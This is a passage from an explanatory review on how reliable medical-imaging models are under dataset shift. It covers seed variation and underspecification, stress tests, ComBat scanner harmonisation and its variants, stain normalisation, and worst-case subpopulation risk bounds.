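The experiment closest to a hospital's situation concerns diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors detect from photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet, using photographs from EyePACS in the United States and from eye hospitals in India. The copies differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. The training photographs came from four types of camera. The standard test set held 3,712 photographs, and the stress test used 287 from a fifth type.

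The ten AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and more than on most of the familiar cameras taken separately. To check whether the small number of photographs explained this, the researchers compared the two standard deviations with a z-test. They estimated the uncertainty with the jackknife, which recomputes a result many times, leaving out part of the data each time. The test gave z = 2.47, with a one-sided p-value of 0.007.

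They also plotted calibration curves for two of the ten copies. The curves were nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth. At a clinic with the new camera, the same predicted probability would mean a different risk depending on which copy the clinic had installed, and no test on the familiar cameras would have revealed the difference.

### Skin types

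In the dermatology experiment, ten copies of a network classified skin conditions from photographs. The stress test measured accuracy separately for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which grades skin by its colour and response to sunlight. Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than overall, but it tends to vary more in small groups anyway. D'Amour and colleagues therefore used a permutation test, which shuffles the skin-type labels among the photographs so that the groups keep their sizes but no longer correspond to skin type. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce at least as much variation between copies as the real grouping.

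| Skin type | Photographs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

The dermatology experiment is much weaker evidence than the ImageNet-C result. Sampling noise explains three of its four results. The result for type IV is suggestive at best, because four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time by chance. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a later summary for general readers, states without this qualification that the seed produced variation within skin-type groups.

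### How much spread a small test set produces

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how much scores on ordinary data vary between random seeds, using 60,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with identical settings. The best and worst networks differed by 1.4 points on the 10,000 test images. Jordan then split those images in half and found that the networks in the top quarter on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their good scores were almost entirely luck.

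The explanation is that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors. If a share εᵢ of training runs gets image *i* wrong, independence implies that the variance of accuracy between runs is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where *n* is the number of test images. The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan also proved that, on average, the variance on a finite test set overstates the variance in true accuracy.

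Suppose that for each image in a third of the test set, one copy in ten gets it wrong, and that all copies agree on the rest. The formula then gives a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on 3,712 images and 1.0 points on 287, though the copies are all equally good. The smaller test set alone makes the spread about 3.6 times as large. AUC follows a different formula, but it is also noisier on fewer images. This weakens the retinal result, because the z-test checks whether the two spreads differ, and the difference in test-set size could by itself cause that. Measuring the spread on random sets of 287 photographs from familiar cameras would be a fairer comparison. The calibration curves add some support for the result, but only for two copies.

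The same reasoning strengthens the ImageNet-C result. ImageNet-C corrupts the 50,000 photographs of the original test set, so both tests are the same size. With that many images, independent errors cannot produce a standard deviation above 0.22 points, but D'Amour and colleagues measured 2.4 points on pixelated photographs. Jordan also found that seeds made a large real difference to accuracy when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

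Real shifts do not always have this effect. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark built from shifts that occur in practice, reports an average standard deviation of 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on ordinary data, leaving out two datasets whose shifted scores come from small subgroups. *WILDS* suggests that the gap may be small because each dataset has several training sources and developers can choose models using a separate set of shifted data. Both give the pipeline information that D'Amour and colleagues withheld from theirs. Another possible reason is that pixelation and blur cause larger differences than new hospitals or users do.

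Spread between seeds also complicates claims that one method beats another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add it to the usual standard error for comparing methods A and B in medical image segmentation, the task of outlining organs or tumours:

SE² = SE²(test patients) + δ_A² + δ_B²,

where δ is the standard deviation across seeds. If δ is 1 point for each method, the last two terms alone give a standard error of 1.4 points. Even with unlimited test patients, method A would need a lead of about 2.3 points before the chance of a wrong ranking fell below 5%. The estimate of 1 point comes from studies with only 16 to 188 test cases, however, so it probably includes noise from the test set that the first term already counts. Sanchez and colleagues concede that their results may overstate the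 problem for large test sets.

### Pretrained models

Pretraining might reduce the problem, since copies that start from the same well-trained network have less room to diverge. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that models fine-tuned from foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data) were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. But this comparison averaged over several models, so the individual fine-tuned models could still differ widely in calibration.

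How much scores vary between seeds seems to depend heavily on the pretrained network. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four chest X-ray models with three further seeds each. For two of them, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.001 or less. For a third, CheXWorld, it was 0.014, and the average AUC was 0.579, compared with 0.616 in the original run. *MVC-Bench* (2026), which tests medical models that combine images and text, found that some networks kept nearly the same calibration across three seeds while others varied considerably. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this variation. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation from three runs ranges from about half to six times the measured value.

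A small test set does not always explain the larger spreads. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained object detectors with three seeds. The dataset with the most test images, 500, had one of the largest relative spreads, and the one with the fewest, 34, had the smallest. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. Under two of the training set-ups, one or two seeds in five did much worse than the rest on all three shifted tests. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, so only the order of the training examples could have caused the difference.

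The largest recent medical experiment, reported in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025), used ordinary test data. The researchers fine-tuned 50 copies for every combination of five kinds of medical image and four architectures, changing only the starting weights of the last layer. All but two of the 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable from the best model of their type, but copies disagreed about the diagnosis for 1.2% of images in one blood-cell setting and 50% in one breast-ultrasound setting. Small test sets partly explain why the models were indistinguishable, since accuracy on the ultrasound images differed by as much as 16 points between copies. The experiment shows that starting weights can change a patient's diagnosis even when the images come from a familiar hospital, but it did not test images from an unfamiliar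 one. Because this kind of disagreement, known as predictive multiplicity, can occur on familiar data, *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats it as separate from underspecification.

Varying only the fine-tuning seed also misses differences that arise in pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model BERT from different seeds, then fine-tuned each 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Ordinary accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. On many stress tests, scores were similar among models fine-tuned from the same copy but differed between copies. A hospital that downloads a pretrained network therefore inherits the effects of one pretraining seed and has no practical way to try others.

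### Stress tests of finished medical models

Doctors have also used stress tests without training many copies of a model. Eche, Schwartz and colleagues proposed stress testing to radiologists in 2021 as a way to overcome underspecification. According to the trade article *Stress testing deep learning models building resilient radiology models*, researchers have since tested the winning model from a 2017 competition to estimate children's bone age. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, a review that adapts a diagram from the 2021 article, found no consensus on what stress testing includes.

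*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) examined networks that matched dermatologists at telling melanoma from ordinary moles. Clinics often photograph a lesion several times in one visit, from different angles and distances. In one collection from a veterans' hospital, 24 of 79 lesions with repeated photographs received inconsistent predictions. Across the test sets, simple changes such as rotation or altered brightness led to wrong predictions for 6.5% to 22% of lesions. Calibration also failed to carry over to the veterans' photographs, where a network with an expected accuracy of 90.7% was right 77.2% of the time.

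The repeated photographs make a particularly convincing contrastive test because only the photograph of the lesion changed, and nobody had to simulate that change. But they show that a particular network is unreliable, not that its pipeline is underspecified. Young and colleagues found similar results for their other networks, which suggests that the networks share a weakness. If so, training more copies and picking the best would not help much.

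### Choosing a model by its stress-test score

If copies really do differ, developers can train several and keep the one that does best on the stress test. D'Amour and colleagues recommend using extra criteria of this kind to choose within F*. However, the winner's score is too optimistic because the same test was used to select it. Suppose ten copies differ in true accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the stress test adds noise with the same standard deviation. The winner will appear about 2.2 points better than average, but its real advantage on new data from the same source will be about 1.1 points. If the copies do not truly differ, the whole advantage is noise, as with the lucky CIFAR-10 networks.

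A developer can get an unbiased score by choosing a model on one part of the stress data and reporting its score on another, though this is hard with only 287 photographs. Reusing the same data may do less harm than this suggests. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, models ranked almost the same as they had on the original, despite years of tuning on it. But those models differed far more in accuracy than copies of one model do.

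Even a valid score on one stress test may not predict a model's score on another. Among copies of a model with equal ordinary scores, D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between stress tests, so the copy that does best on pixelated images may not do best on blurred ones. Similarly, a hospital that selects a model using images from camera five has some evidence of how it will perform on that camera, but little of how it will perform on camera six. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues prefer tests designed for each application to a standard benchmark.

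### Variation that nobody listed

All three kinds of stress test require someone to name an attribute, a shift or a change to the input. They can test a new value of a known attribute, or a known mechanism of unknown strength, but not a cause that nobody has thought of. A theoretical result from D'Amour and colleagues suggests that no fixed list of tests can be complete. For a simple network with a random first layer, they derived a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error but hardly affected an independently trained copy with the same error on unshifted data. The direction of the harmful shift depended on the network's random weights, so it differed from copy to copy. However, this is a worst case, because the distortions from a new scanner are not tailored to a particular model's weaknesses. Miller and colleagues showed that a shift in a random direction creates little difference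 in performance between linear classifiers.

Comparing copies can still give some warning of an unlisted change, because it requires neither labels nor any idea of what has changed. Pairs of BiT copies disagreed on 6.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but 25.3% of ObjectNet photographs. Lockfisch and colleagues propose running several copies in the clinic and sending a case to a doctor when they disagree. This fails if every copy relies on the same shortcut, and Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 copies got wrong in the same way.

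Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, object more broadly that most tests, including those on shifted data, estimate how often a model errs on some distribution. This gives every error equal weight, although misclassifying a can in the street is a much smaller mistake for a self-driving car than misclassifying a pedestrian. The 1% of cases that a model with 99% accuracy gets wrong could include dangerous failures, and averaging over a different distribution might not reveal them either. Rostamzadeh and colleagues propose borrowing from software engineering by writing individual test cases for rare but serious situations, ranking them by severity, testing the model together with the systems around it, and publishing which tests it passed.

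The objection applies to the seed-variation protocol wherever it compares averages, such as accuracy on ImageNet-C and AUC on the retinal photographs. Contrastive tests partly answer the objection because they examine individual cases. But a list of rare situations can be incomplete, just as a list of shifts can, because someone has to think of each one. A software team can add a test whenever a user reports a bug, and D'Amour and Heller expect stress tests to need similar revision because requirements and conditions of use keep changing.

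## The view that source differences should be removed from the data first

A stress test may reveal that a model fails on scans from a new machine, but it does not change the scans. People who favour harmonisation first adjust the data from several sources to reduce site effects, the systematic differences that come from the site and not from the patients, while preserving real differences.

The idea comes from studies that pool data to gain statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Suppose hospitals A and B scan equal numbers of people and measure the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Readings at A average 2.5 mm with a standard deviation of 0.10, and readings at B average 2.7 mm with a standard deviation of 0.20. The average variance within a hospital is 0.025, but the variance of the pooled readings is 0.035 because the two averages differ.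 The sample size needed to detect a given difference between patients and controls is proportional to the variance, so if both hospitals have the same mix of patients and controls, a study that ignores which hospital each reading came from needs 40% more people. Richter, Winzeck and colleagues (2022) warn in *Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods for magnetic resonance imaging* that this extra noise could cancel the benefit of pooling more patients.

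Supporters expect the same correction to help predictive models. If the differences between sources are removed, a model cannot use a scanner's signature as a shortcut or fail at a new hospital because of those differences. In *Distributed Harmonization*, Hoang, Pang and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that site bias makes predictions unstable and less accurate on unseen data.

Harmonisation also does not require knowing why two scanners differ, only which scanner produced each image. It can therefore correct for causes nobody thought of, as long as they vary with the recorded labels. In the ovarian cancer data, a correction for chip type would have missed the apparent change of protocol, and correcting for that change would have required a record of when it happened.

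### From gene chips to brain scans

The most widely used method, ComBat, comes from genomics. Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and laboratories process them in batches. Leek, Scharpf and colleagues trace differences between batches, known as batch effects, to laboratory conditions, reagent lots and differences between staff in *Tackling the widespread and critical impact of batch effects in high-throughput data*. Earlier corrections often needed more than 25 samples per batch, and most microarray studies had far fewer. Johnson, Rabinovic and Li designed ComBat for small batches in *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data* (2007). Chen, Grennan and colleagues compared six correction programs in *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* (2011), and ComBat did best by most measures.

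Fortin, Parker and colleagues (2017) brought ComBat to brain imaging in *Harmonization of multi-site diffusion tensor imaging data*. They used diffusion scans, which track the movement of water through brain tissue, from 205 healthy people and two scanners. Two standard measures depended heavily on the scanner: fractional anisotropy (how strongly the movement favours one direction) and mean diffusivity (how much the water moves overall). Pooling the raw data could therefore do more harm than good. Of the corrections they compared, ComBat removed the scanner differences best, and it preserved the relation between the measures and age.

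A second paper, *Harmonization of cortical thickness measurements across scanners and sites* (Fortin, Cullen and colleagues, 2017), extended the work to cortical thickness on 11 scanners. In one of its two datasets, a depression study with 187 participants at four sites, median thickness differed between sites (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰). Readings were thinner on average at one site and more variable at two others, so a correction had to adjust both the average and the spread.

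Researchers still use ComBat regularly. *Regional brain morphology and current antidepressant use* (2025) applied it to 32 international cohorts because site differences remained after every cohort had followed the same image-processing protocol. *Mega-Analysis of Structural Brain Imaging in Functional Neurological Disorder* (2026) also used it.

### How ComBat works

ComBat assumes that each measurement follows

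y_ijv = α_v + X_ij β_v + γ_iv + δ_iv ε_ijv.

Here *y* is the measurement of feature *v*, such as the thickness of one brain region, for person *j* at site *i*. In earlier sections *y* was a label. The overall average of the feature is α_v. X_ij holds the person's recorded attributes, such as age and sex, and β_v gives their effects. The site adds γ_iv to every reading and multiplies the random variation ε_ijv by δ_iv. The calculation has three steps.

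1. **Standardise.** Ordinary regression estimates α_v, β_v and the typical spread σ_v. ComBat then computes z_ijv = (y_ijv − α_v − X_ij β_v) / σ_v, which puts all features on one scale and sets aside the effects of age and sex.
2. **Estimate the site effects.** For each site and feature, the average of *z* gives a first estimate of γ_iv, and its standard deviation gives a first estimate of δ_iv. ComBat then improves both by shrinkage, explained below.
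3. **Adjust.** The harmonised value is (σ_v / δ_iv)(z_ijv − γ_iv) + α_v + X_ij β_v, which removes the site's effects and puts back those of age and sex.

The two hospitals above are an example with one feature, no recorded attributes and no shrinkage. The overall average is 2.6 mm, and σ is √0.025, or about 0.158. Suppose one person at each hospital has a reading of 2.6 mm.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
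|---|---|---|
| Standardised reading, z | 0 | 0 |
| Site shift, γ | −0.63 | 0.63 |
| Site spread, δ | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| (z − γ) / δ | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Harmonised reading | 2.76 mm | 2.52 mm |

The same reading is one standard deviation above average at A and half a standard deviation below average at B, and the harmonised values preserve those positions on a common scale. The harmonised values are not necessarily closer to the truth. Garcia-Dias, Scarpazza and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neuroharmony* that harmonisation makes the distortion the same for everyone but does not remove it. If both scanners overestimate thickness, the harmonised values will also be too high.

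#### Why the recorded attributes matter

If the people at A are 20 years older on average than those at B, and the cortex thins by 0.005 mm a year, age explains 0.1 mm of the 0.2 mm difference between the hospitals. ComBat removes only the other 0.1 mm if its model includes age, but otherwise it removes the whole difference and makes the people at A look as though their brains had aged less than they have.

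This works only if the sites overlap enough in age for the regression to separate age from site. Fortin and Cullen's team combined their two datasets to study how the cortex changes over a lifetime. Participants in one were 18 to 65 years old and those in the other were 58 to 95, so the datasets overlap only between ages 58 and 65. Outside that range, separating the effects of ageing from those of the scanner depends on assuming that cortical thickness changes with age in a straight line. The regression also cannot protect an attribute that nobody recorded, such as how ill the patients are.

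#### Shrinkage

A site with five scans gives a poor estimate of its own γ for any one brain region. But it has measured many regions, and a scanner that reads high in most of them probably reads high in the next one too. ComBat therefore assumes that a site's γ values across features follow a normal distribution with mean γ_i and variance τ_i², and estimates both from the data. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. With N_i people at the site, the improved estimate is

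γ*_iv = (N_i τ_i² γ̂_iv + δ_iv² γ_i) / (N_i τ_i² + δ_iv²),

where γ̂_iv is the first estimate. Suppose γ̂ is 0.9 for one region, the site's average over all regions is 0.3, τ² is 0.1 and δ² is 1. With five people, the estimate shrinks to 0.5, most of the way to the site's average. With 100 people, it is 0.85, close to the region's own value. ComBat treats δ² in a similar way, with an inverse gamma distribution in place of the normal one. Each estimate depends on the other, so the program alternates between them until they settle.

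Shrinkage can mislead if a scanner affects some features differently from the rest. Richter and colleagues suspect this happens with the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, because scanner settings may affect fluid and tissue differently. They could not harmonise the fluid separately because ComBat needs to pool information from more than one feature, and they had only one fluid region.

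ComBat also can only shift and stretch the distribution of readings from each source. In the data behind *Neuroharmony*, the distribution from one scanner had two peaks for some regions, including the white matter of the cerebellum. Shifting and stretching cannot merge two peaks into one, and that scanner remained distinguishable from some of the others after harmonisation. Garcia-Dias and colleagues could not explain the second peak by the participants' age and sex or by the scanning protocol.

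### What the extensions repair

ComBat-GAM fits smooth curves for age and similar attributes, where ordinary ComBat fits straight lines. Brain volumes do not change at a constant rate from childhood to old age. If sites cover different ages, a straight line will fit some of them badly, and ordinary ComBat will treat the poor fit as a site effect.

Longitudinal ComBat (Beer, 2020) is for studies that scan the same people repeatedly. Ordinary ComBat treats two scans of one person as if they came from two people. The longitudinal version gives each person their own baseline, and optionally their own rate of change, so that stable differences between people do not count as random variation. Richter and colleagues report that in Beer's tests, the longitudinal version detected changes in cortical thickness better than ordinary ComBat.

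After ComBat, each region has a similar average and spread at every site, but two regions may still vary together more closely at one site than at another, and a classifier could use that to recognise the site. To reduce such differences, CovBat first runs ComBat, then finds the main patterns in which regions vary together (their principal components) and harmonises each person's scores on those patterns.

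Federated versions of ComBat keep scans inside each hospital because of privacy rules. In Distributed ComBat, each hospital computes estimates from its own patients and sends only those to a central server, which combines them and returns the shared values. Hoang and colleagues describe a later version, Federated Learning ComBat, that also allows nonlinear effects of age.

### Changing the images themselves

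ComBat usually adjusts measurements that software has already extracted from a scan. A harmonised value for fractional anisotropy is no use to a researcher who needs a different measure, or to a neural network that takes the whole image as input. Mirzaalian, Ning and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-site harmonization of diffusion MRI data in a registration framework*, instead harmonised the raw diffusion signal, from which researchers can compute any diffusion measure.

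In pathology, the usual method is stain normalisation. Laboratories colour tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The shades vary between laboratories, and this was a large part of the shift in the Camelyon17 slides. Let I be the light that passes through a point on the slide in one colour channel, and I₀ the light with no tissue there. Then −log(I/I₀) is approximately a sum of the two stains' contributions:

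−log(I/I₀) = h·s_H + e·s_E,

where *h* and *e* are the amounts of haematoxylin and eosin at that point, and s_H and s_E describe how strongly each stain absorbs that colour. The program estimates s_H and s_E for the slide, solves for *h* and *e* at every point, and rebuilds the image with the values of s_H and s_E from a reference slide.

Replacing the shades in this way does not change the shapes. Many versions also rescale *h* and *e* to match the reference, which is riskier. A slide may contain little haematoxylin because the laboratory stained it weakly or because the nuclei take up less stain. Rescaling corrects for weak staining, but it also hides differences in how much stain the nuclei take up, and pathologists rely partly on the appearance of nuclei to recognise cancer.

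Learned image translation goes further by training one neural network to redraw images from scanner A in the style of scanner B, while a second is trained to distinguish the redrawn images from real ones. The first improves until the second cannot tell them apart. This method doesn't need images of the same patient from both scanners, but it rewards the first network for matching everything about B's images, including the patients in them. Suppose 10% of A's images and 50% of B's show a tumour. To match B perfectly, half of the redrawn images would have to show tumours, so the network would have to add tumours to at least 40% of A's images. Designers often add another network that translates from B to A, and require that translating an image to B's style and back return the original. This discourages arbitrary changes, but the B-to-A network can remove a tumour that the first network added.

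Balanced groups of patients reduce this danger, and Richter and colleagues note that methods for harmonising whole images often require participants of similar age and sex at each site. These methods also require hospitals to share the images and pay for more computing. The surest way to check that a translated image still shows the same anatomy is paired re-acquisition, in which the same patients are scanned at both hospitals. A developer who only has unmatched data from the two hospitals cannot easily check this.

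### Volunteers who travelled between scanners

The same difficulty affects ComBat. Nobody can tell whether a method removed the right amount of a difference without knowing how much of it came from the scanner. *Comparison of different approaches to manage multi-site magnetic resonance spectroscopy clinical data* (La, Bell and colleagues, 2023) used 545 datasets from six scanners to compare brain chemistry in children with concussion and children with injured limbs. The study handled the scanner differences in seven ways. Six showed no difference between the groups, and the seventh, a regression with the scanner as a covariate, showed a difference in two of five chemicals.

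The four largest sites showed no group difference when La and colleagues analysed them separately, so the single positive result was probably false. The researchers took their findings as support for ComBat, but three of the six analyses that found no difference did not use ComBat either. The seventh analysis, which produced the positive result, may also have had a simpler fault. The published results of a related regression give one coefficient for all five sites, which suggests that the software treated the site numbers as points on a scale. If the researchers entered the six scanners the same way, the positive result reflects that choice and is weak evidence about regression in general.

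Richter and colleagues had a better standard of comparison because they scanned the same people on different machines. They used 161 scans of 73 healthy volunteers from four machines in Cambridge and Turku, with one protocol for structural images and five for diffusion images. They counted each combination of site, machine and protocol as a separate scanner. Some volunteers had two scans on one scanner within 180 days, which shows how much readings vary without a change of scanner. Others had two scans on different scanners, and any additional variation between those is the scanner effect. A third group had a first scan and then, at least a year later, one on the same scanner and one on another. For this group, the change measured on the same scanner was treated as the true change over time.

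The team tested ordinary ComBat, longitudinal ComBat and ComBat-GAM. It measured agreement with the true change using a correlation, where 1 means the whole change is still visible and 0 means none of it is.

| | Structural measures | Diffusion measures |
|---|---|---|
| People with two scans on one scanner | 62 | 39 |
| People with scans on two scanners | 23 | 32 |
| People followed for over a year | 17 | 14 |
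| Scanner effect before harmonising | None significant | Small to large in most regions |
| Agreement with true change, before | Mostly above 0.5 | Mostly below 0.5 |
| Agreement with true change, after | Slightly lower, and clearly lower in some regions | Restored |

This is good evidence for harmonising diffusion scans. All three methods removed every significant scanner effect in the short-term data except one, in the white matter of the upper brain, which they reduced. *Utility of Harmonisation for Fixel‐Based Metrics in Travelling Subjects and Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), which also used scans of the same people on several machines, found differences to correct. Its diffusion measures were stable when a person returned to the same scanner but differed substantially across sites, scanner models and protocols.

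Harmonising structural scans did not help and did some harm. All three methods hid part of the true change in the thickness of the whole cortex. Two of them, ordinary ComBat and ComBat-GAM, also hid part of the true change in ventricle volume and increased the scanner effect on that volume by 3 percentage points.

Correcting for scanner differences can introduce errors even when the scanners are identical. Suppose two identical scanners each scan 20 different people, whose cortical thickness has a standard deviation of 0.15 mm. The two averages will differ by chance, typically by about 0.05 mm. ComBat removes most of this difference as a scanner effect. Anyone who then moves from one scanner to the other will appear to gain or lose up to 0.05 mm of cortex, which could obscure a small real change.

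These structural results probably do not apply to every pooled study. All the machines were Siemens models with the same settings for structural images, and one team processed every scan, so ComBat had unusually little to remove. Only 23 people were scanned on two scanners, so the study could also have missed a small effect. Earlier studies that found a benefit from harmonising structural data had combined different manufacturers and settings. Richter and colleagues conclude that harmonisation is optional for structural scans from uniform equipment, and they would not harmonise ventricle volumes. Most researchers have no travelling volunteers, so they cannot tell whether their own data have a scanner effect, and many harmonise just in case.

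### A scanner that nobody has sampled

A hospital that installs a trained model usually has a scanner that was not in the training data, so ComBat has no γ or δ for it. Brainder (2026), a neuroimaging blog, provides functions that estimate ComBat's parameters from training data and apply them to test data without refitting, which keeps information about the test data out of training. These functions work only if the scanner appears in both the training and test data, so researchers cannot use them when they leave a whole site out for testing. Brainder also warns against listing the diagnosis among the attributes to preserve when the model must predict it, because this leaks the answer into the data.

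ComBat corrects new patients' scans less well even when the scanner is familiar. Fitzgerald and Talavage (2025), in *Evaluating Transferability of ComBat Harmonization of Diffusion Tensor Magnetic Resonance Imaging Data*, used diffusion scans of 314 adolescents from a General Electric scanner in San Diego and a Siemens scanner in Oregon. They estimated ComBat's parameters from some participants and applied them to others. This reduced the differences between sites, and worked better with more training participants, but fitting ComBat to everyone always worked better still. A study could add 10% to 25% more people this way for fractional anisotropy, and at most 10% for mean diffusivity, before ComBat had to be refitted to the pooled data.

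The comparison is somewhat biased against the saved parameters. After the full fit, groups from the two sites differed slightly less than two random groups from a single site did. Fitzgerald and Talavage suspect that ComBat removed some real variation. This would happen if it equalises the averages of the same people being compared, which also removes differences that arose by chance. Parameters estimated from other people cannot remove those chance differences, so they may appear to do worse partly because they preserve real variation.

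#### Borrowing from similar scanners

Hoang and colleagues propose Cluster ComBat, which relies on many sites using similar machines. It sorts the training data into clusters by their measurements and estimates one set of site effects per cluster instead of one per site. It corrects a scan from a new site using the nearest cluster's estimates, so nobody has to contact the old sites and refit. Cluster ComBat outperformed ordinary ComBat on brain scans from an Alzheimer's disease study and on simulated data.

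The simulation favoured the method because its sites shared their effects in clusters. With real patients, the clusters may partly reflect biology. The main version sorts individual scans rather than sites, so people whose brains have shrunk could end up in their own cluster, and ComBat would then remove some of the difference between them and healthy people. The version for hospitals that cannot share data sorts sites, but it must first estimate parameters from a sample at the new site, which Cluster ComBat was meant to avoid.

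#### Predicting the correction from image quality

*Neuroharmony* needs only one image from the new scanner. Garcia-Dias and colleagues assembled scans of 15,026 healthy people from 62 scanners and computed 68 quality measures for each image, such as the contrast between tissue types relative to noise. These measures tend to differ between scanners. The team ran ComBat on the training scans. For each of 101 brain regions, they then trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict ComBat's correction from the quality measures, the person's age and sex, and the uncorrected volumes.

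The team tested the correction on 454 people from 16 scanners that it had kept out of both the ComBat fit and the training. It compared the distribution of each region's corrected volume with that in the harmonised training data. Many regions differed clearly before correction. Afterwards, seven of the 101 failed the test, which counted a region as different only if the p-value was below 0.001. The seven included both lateral ventricles and the third ventricle.

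This is a promising result for a hard problem, but the test was fairly lenient. Of the 454 people, 313 came from a single UK Biobank scanner, and the training data included another scanner from the same study. Eleven of the other scanners had ten people or fewer. Because the test pooled all 16 scanners, it could have missed corrections that were too high for one small scanner and too low for another. The test also didn't show that any one person's correction was right, which would have required scanning the same people on a scanner from the training data.

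Garcia-Dias and colleagues do not know whether the tool works for patients, because everyone in their data was healthy. Patients who move more in the scanner, for example, would have lower-quality images for reasons unrelated to the machine. The tool warns users when an image's quality measures fall outside the range of the training data. They still recommend ordinary ComBat wherever a sample from each scanner exists.

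A hospital could collect such a sample before it starts using a model. *Neuroharmony* accepted scanners with data from as few as five people, but the average of five readings has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations, and with 20 readings it is still 0.22. If the first 20 patients are also sicker than the people in the training data in ways that age and sex do not capture, ComBat will subtract part of the effect of their illness from every later patient's readings.

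## The view that the worst case should be bounded without naming the shift

A stress test requires someone to think of the change, and ComBat requires readings from the new scanner. A developer who can't anticipate the change and has no such readings can still search the existing test data for the most harmful shift of a given size and estimate how badly the model would do under it. Supporters argue that if the model does acceptably under that shift, it will do acceptably under every other shift of the same size, whatever the cause.

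The mathematics comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to minimise its loss under the worst distribution in some set. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested several such methods on patient data, and none consistently beat ordinary training, even for the subgroup that fared worst. Other researchers use the same mathematics for the easier task of evaluating an existing model.

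### The worst subgroup of a given size

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness to Dataset Shift*, describe the size of a shift by a number α between 0 and 1. The worst-case subpopulation risk at α is the highest expected loss in any subgroup that makes up at least a fraction 1 − α of the data. At α = 0 the only such subgroup is the whole dataset, and as α approaches 1 the subgroup can be very small.

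| Type | Share of patients | Error rate | Share of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.02 | None |
| Second | 20% | 0.10 | Half |
| Third | 10% | 0.66 | Half |

The average error is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.66 = 0.10. The worst 20% of cases (α = 0.8) are all of the third type and half of the second, so their average error is (0.66 + 0.10)/2 = 0.38.

Keeping only a fifth of the data makes each remaining case count five times as much. The bound of 0.38 therefore holds at any new source, whatever caused the mix of patients to change, as long as no type of patient is more than five times as common as before and the error rate within each type stays the same.

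The types must be defined by recorded attributes such as age, not by whether the model got a case right. If the search could pick out individual mistakes, the worst 10% of cases would have an error rate of 1 for every model with an average error of 0.10, so the bound would not distinguish between those models.

### Letting only some variables shift

A worst-case search that can shift every input tends to find implausible populations. Suppose a reviewer wants to know how well a diagnostic model would perform if doctors ordered blood tests differently. That change would not alter anyone's age, but when Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the inputs shift, the worst-case patients had a very different age distribution from the real ones.

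They therefore divide the variables into three sets. The distribution of C stays fixed, W may shift for any given value of C, and V contains everything else. The joint distribution is

P(V | W, C) P(W | C) P(C),

and only the middle factor changes. For test ordering, W records whether a doctor ordered the test, and C contains the patient's age, sex and disease status. The search selects a fraction 1 − α of cases separately for each value of C, so the mix of patients stays the same while the share of them tested can change.

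The data do not contain the error rate for each type of patient, only whether the model was right about each person. A second model has to predict the expected loss μ from W and C. When C is empty, the worst-case risk is

min over η of { η + E[max(μ − η, 0)] / (1 − α) },

where the best η is the cut-off above which a case belongs to the worst subgroup. In the example above, η is 0.10 and only the third type exceeds it, by 0.56, which gives 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.56/0.2 = 0.38. When C is not empty, each value of C has its own cut-off.

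Errors in the second model's predictions affect the bound. If it predicted an error rate of 0.50 for the third type instead of 0.66, the formula would give 0.30. Subbaswamy and colleagues correct for this by adding the average difference between actual and predicted losses in the selected subgroup, here 0.08, which brings the result back to 0.38. They also fit the second model on some patients and apply it to others. According to their proof, the error of this "debiased" estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N patients, even if the second model's error shrinks more slowly. The standard error still grows in proportion to 1/(1 − α), so bounds for small subgroups need a lot of data.

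Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) develop a similar estimator in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. They dispute that the earlier estimator is debiased, since it estimates the cut-off η separately. This criticism may be overstated, because the derivative of the formula with respect to η is zero at the correct cut-off, so small errors in η should have little effect.

### Sepsis and the ordering of tests

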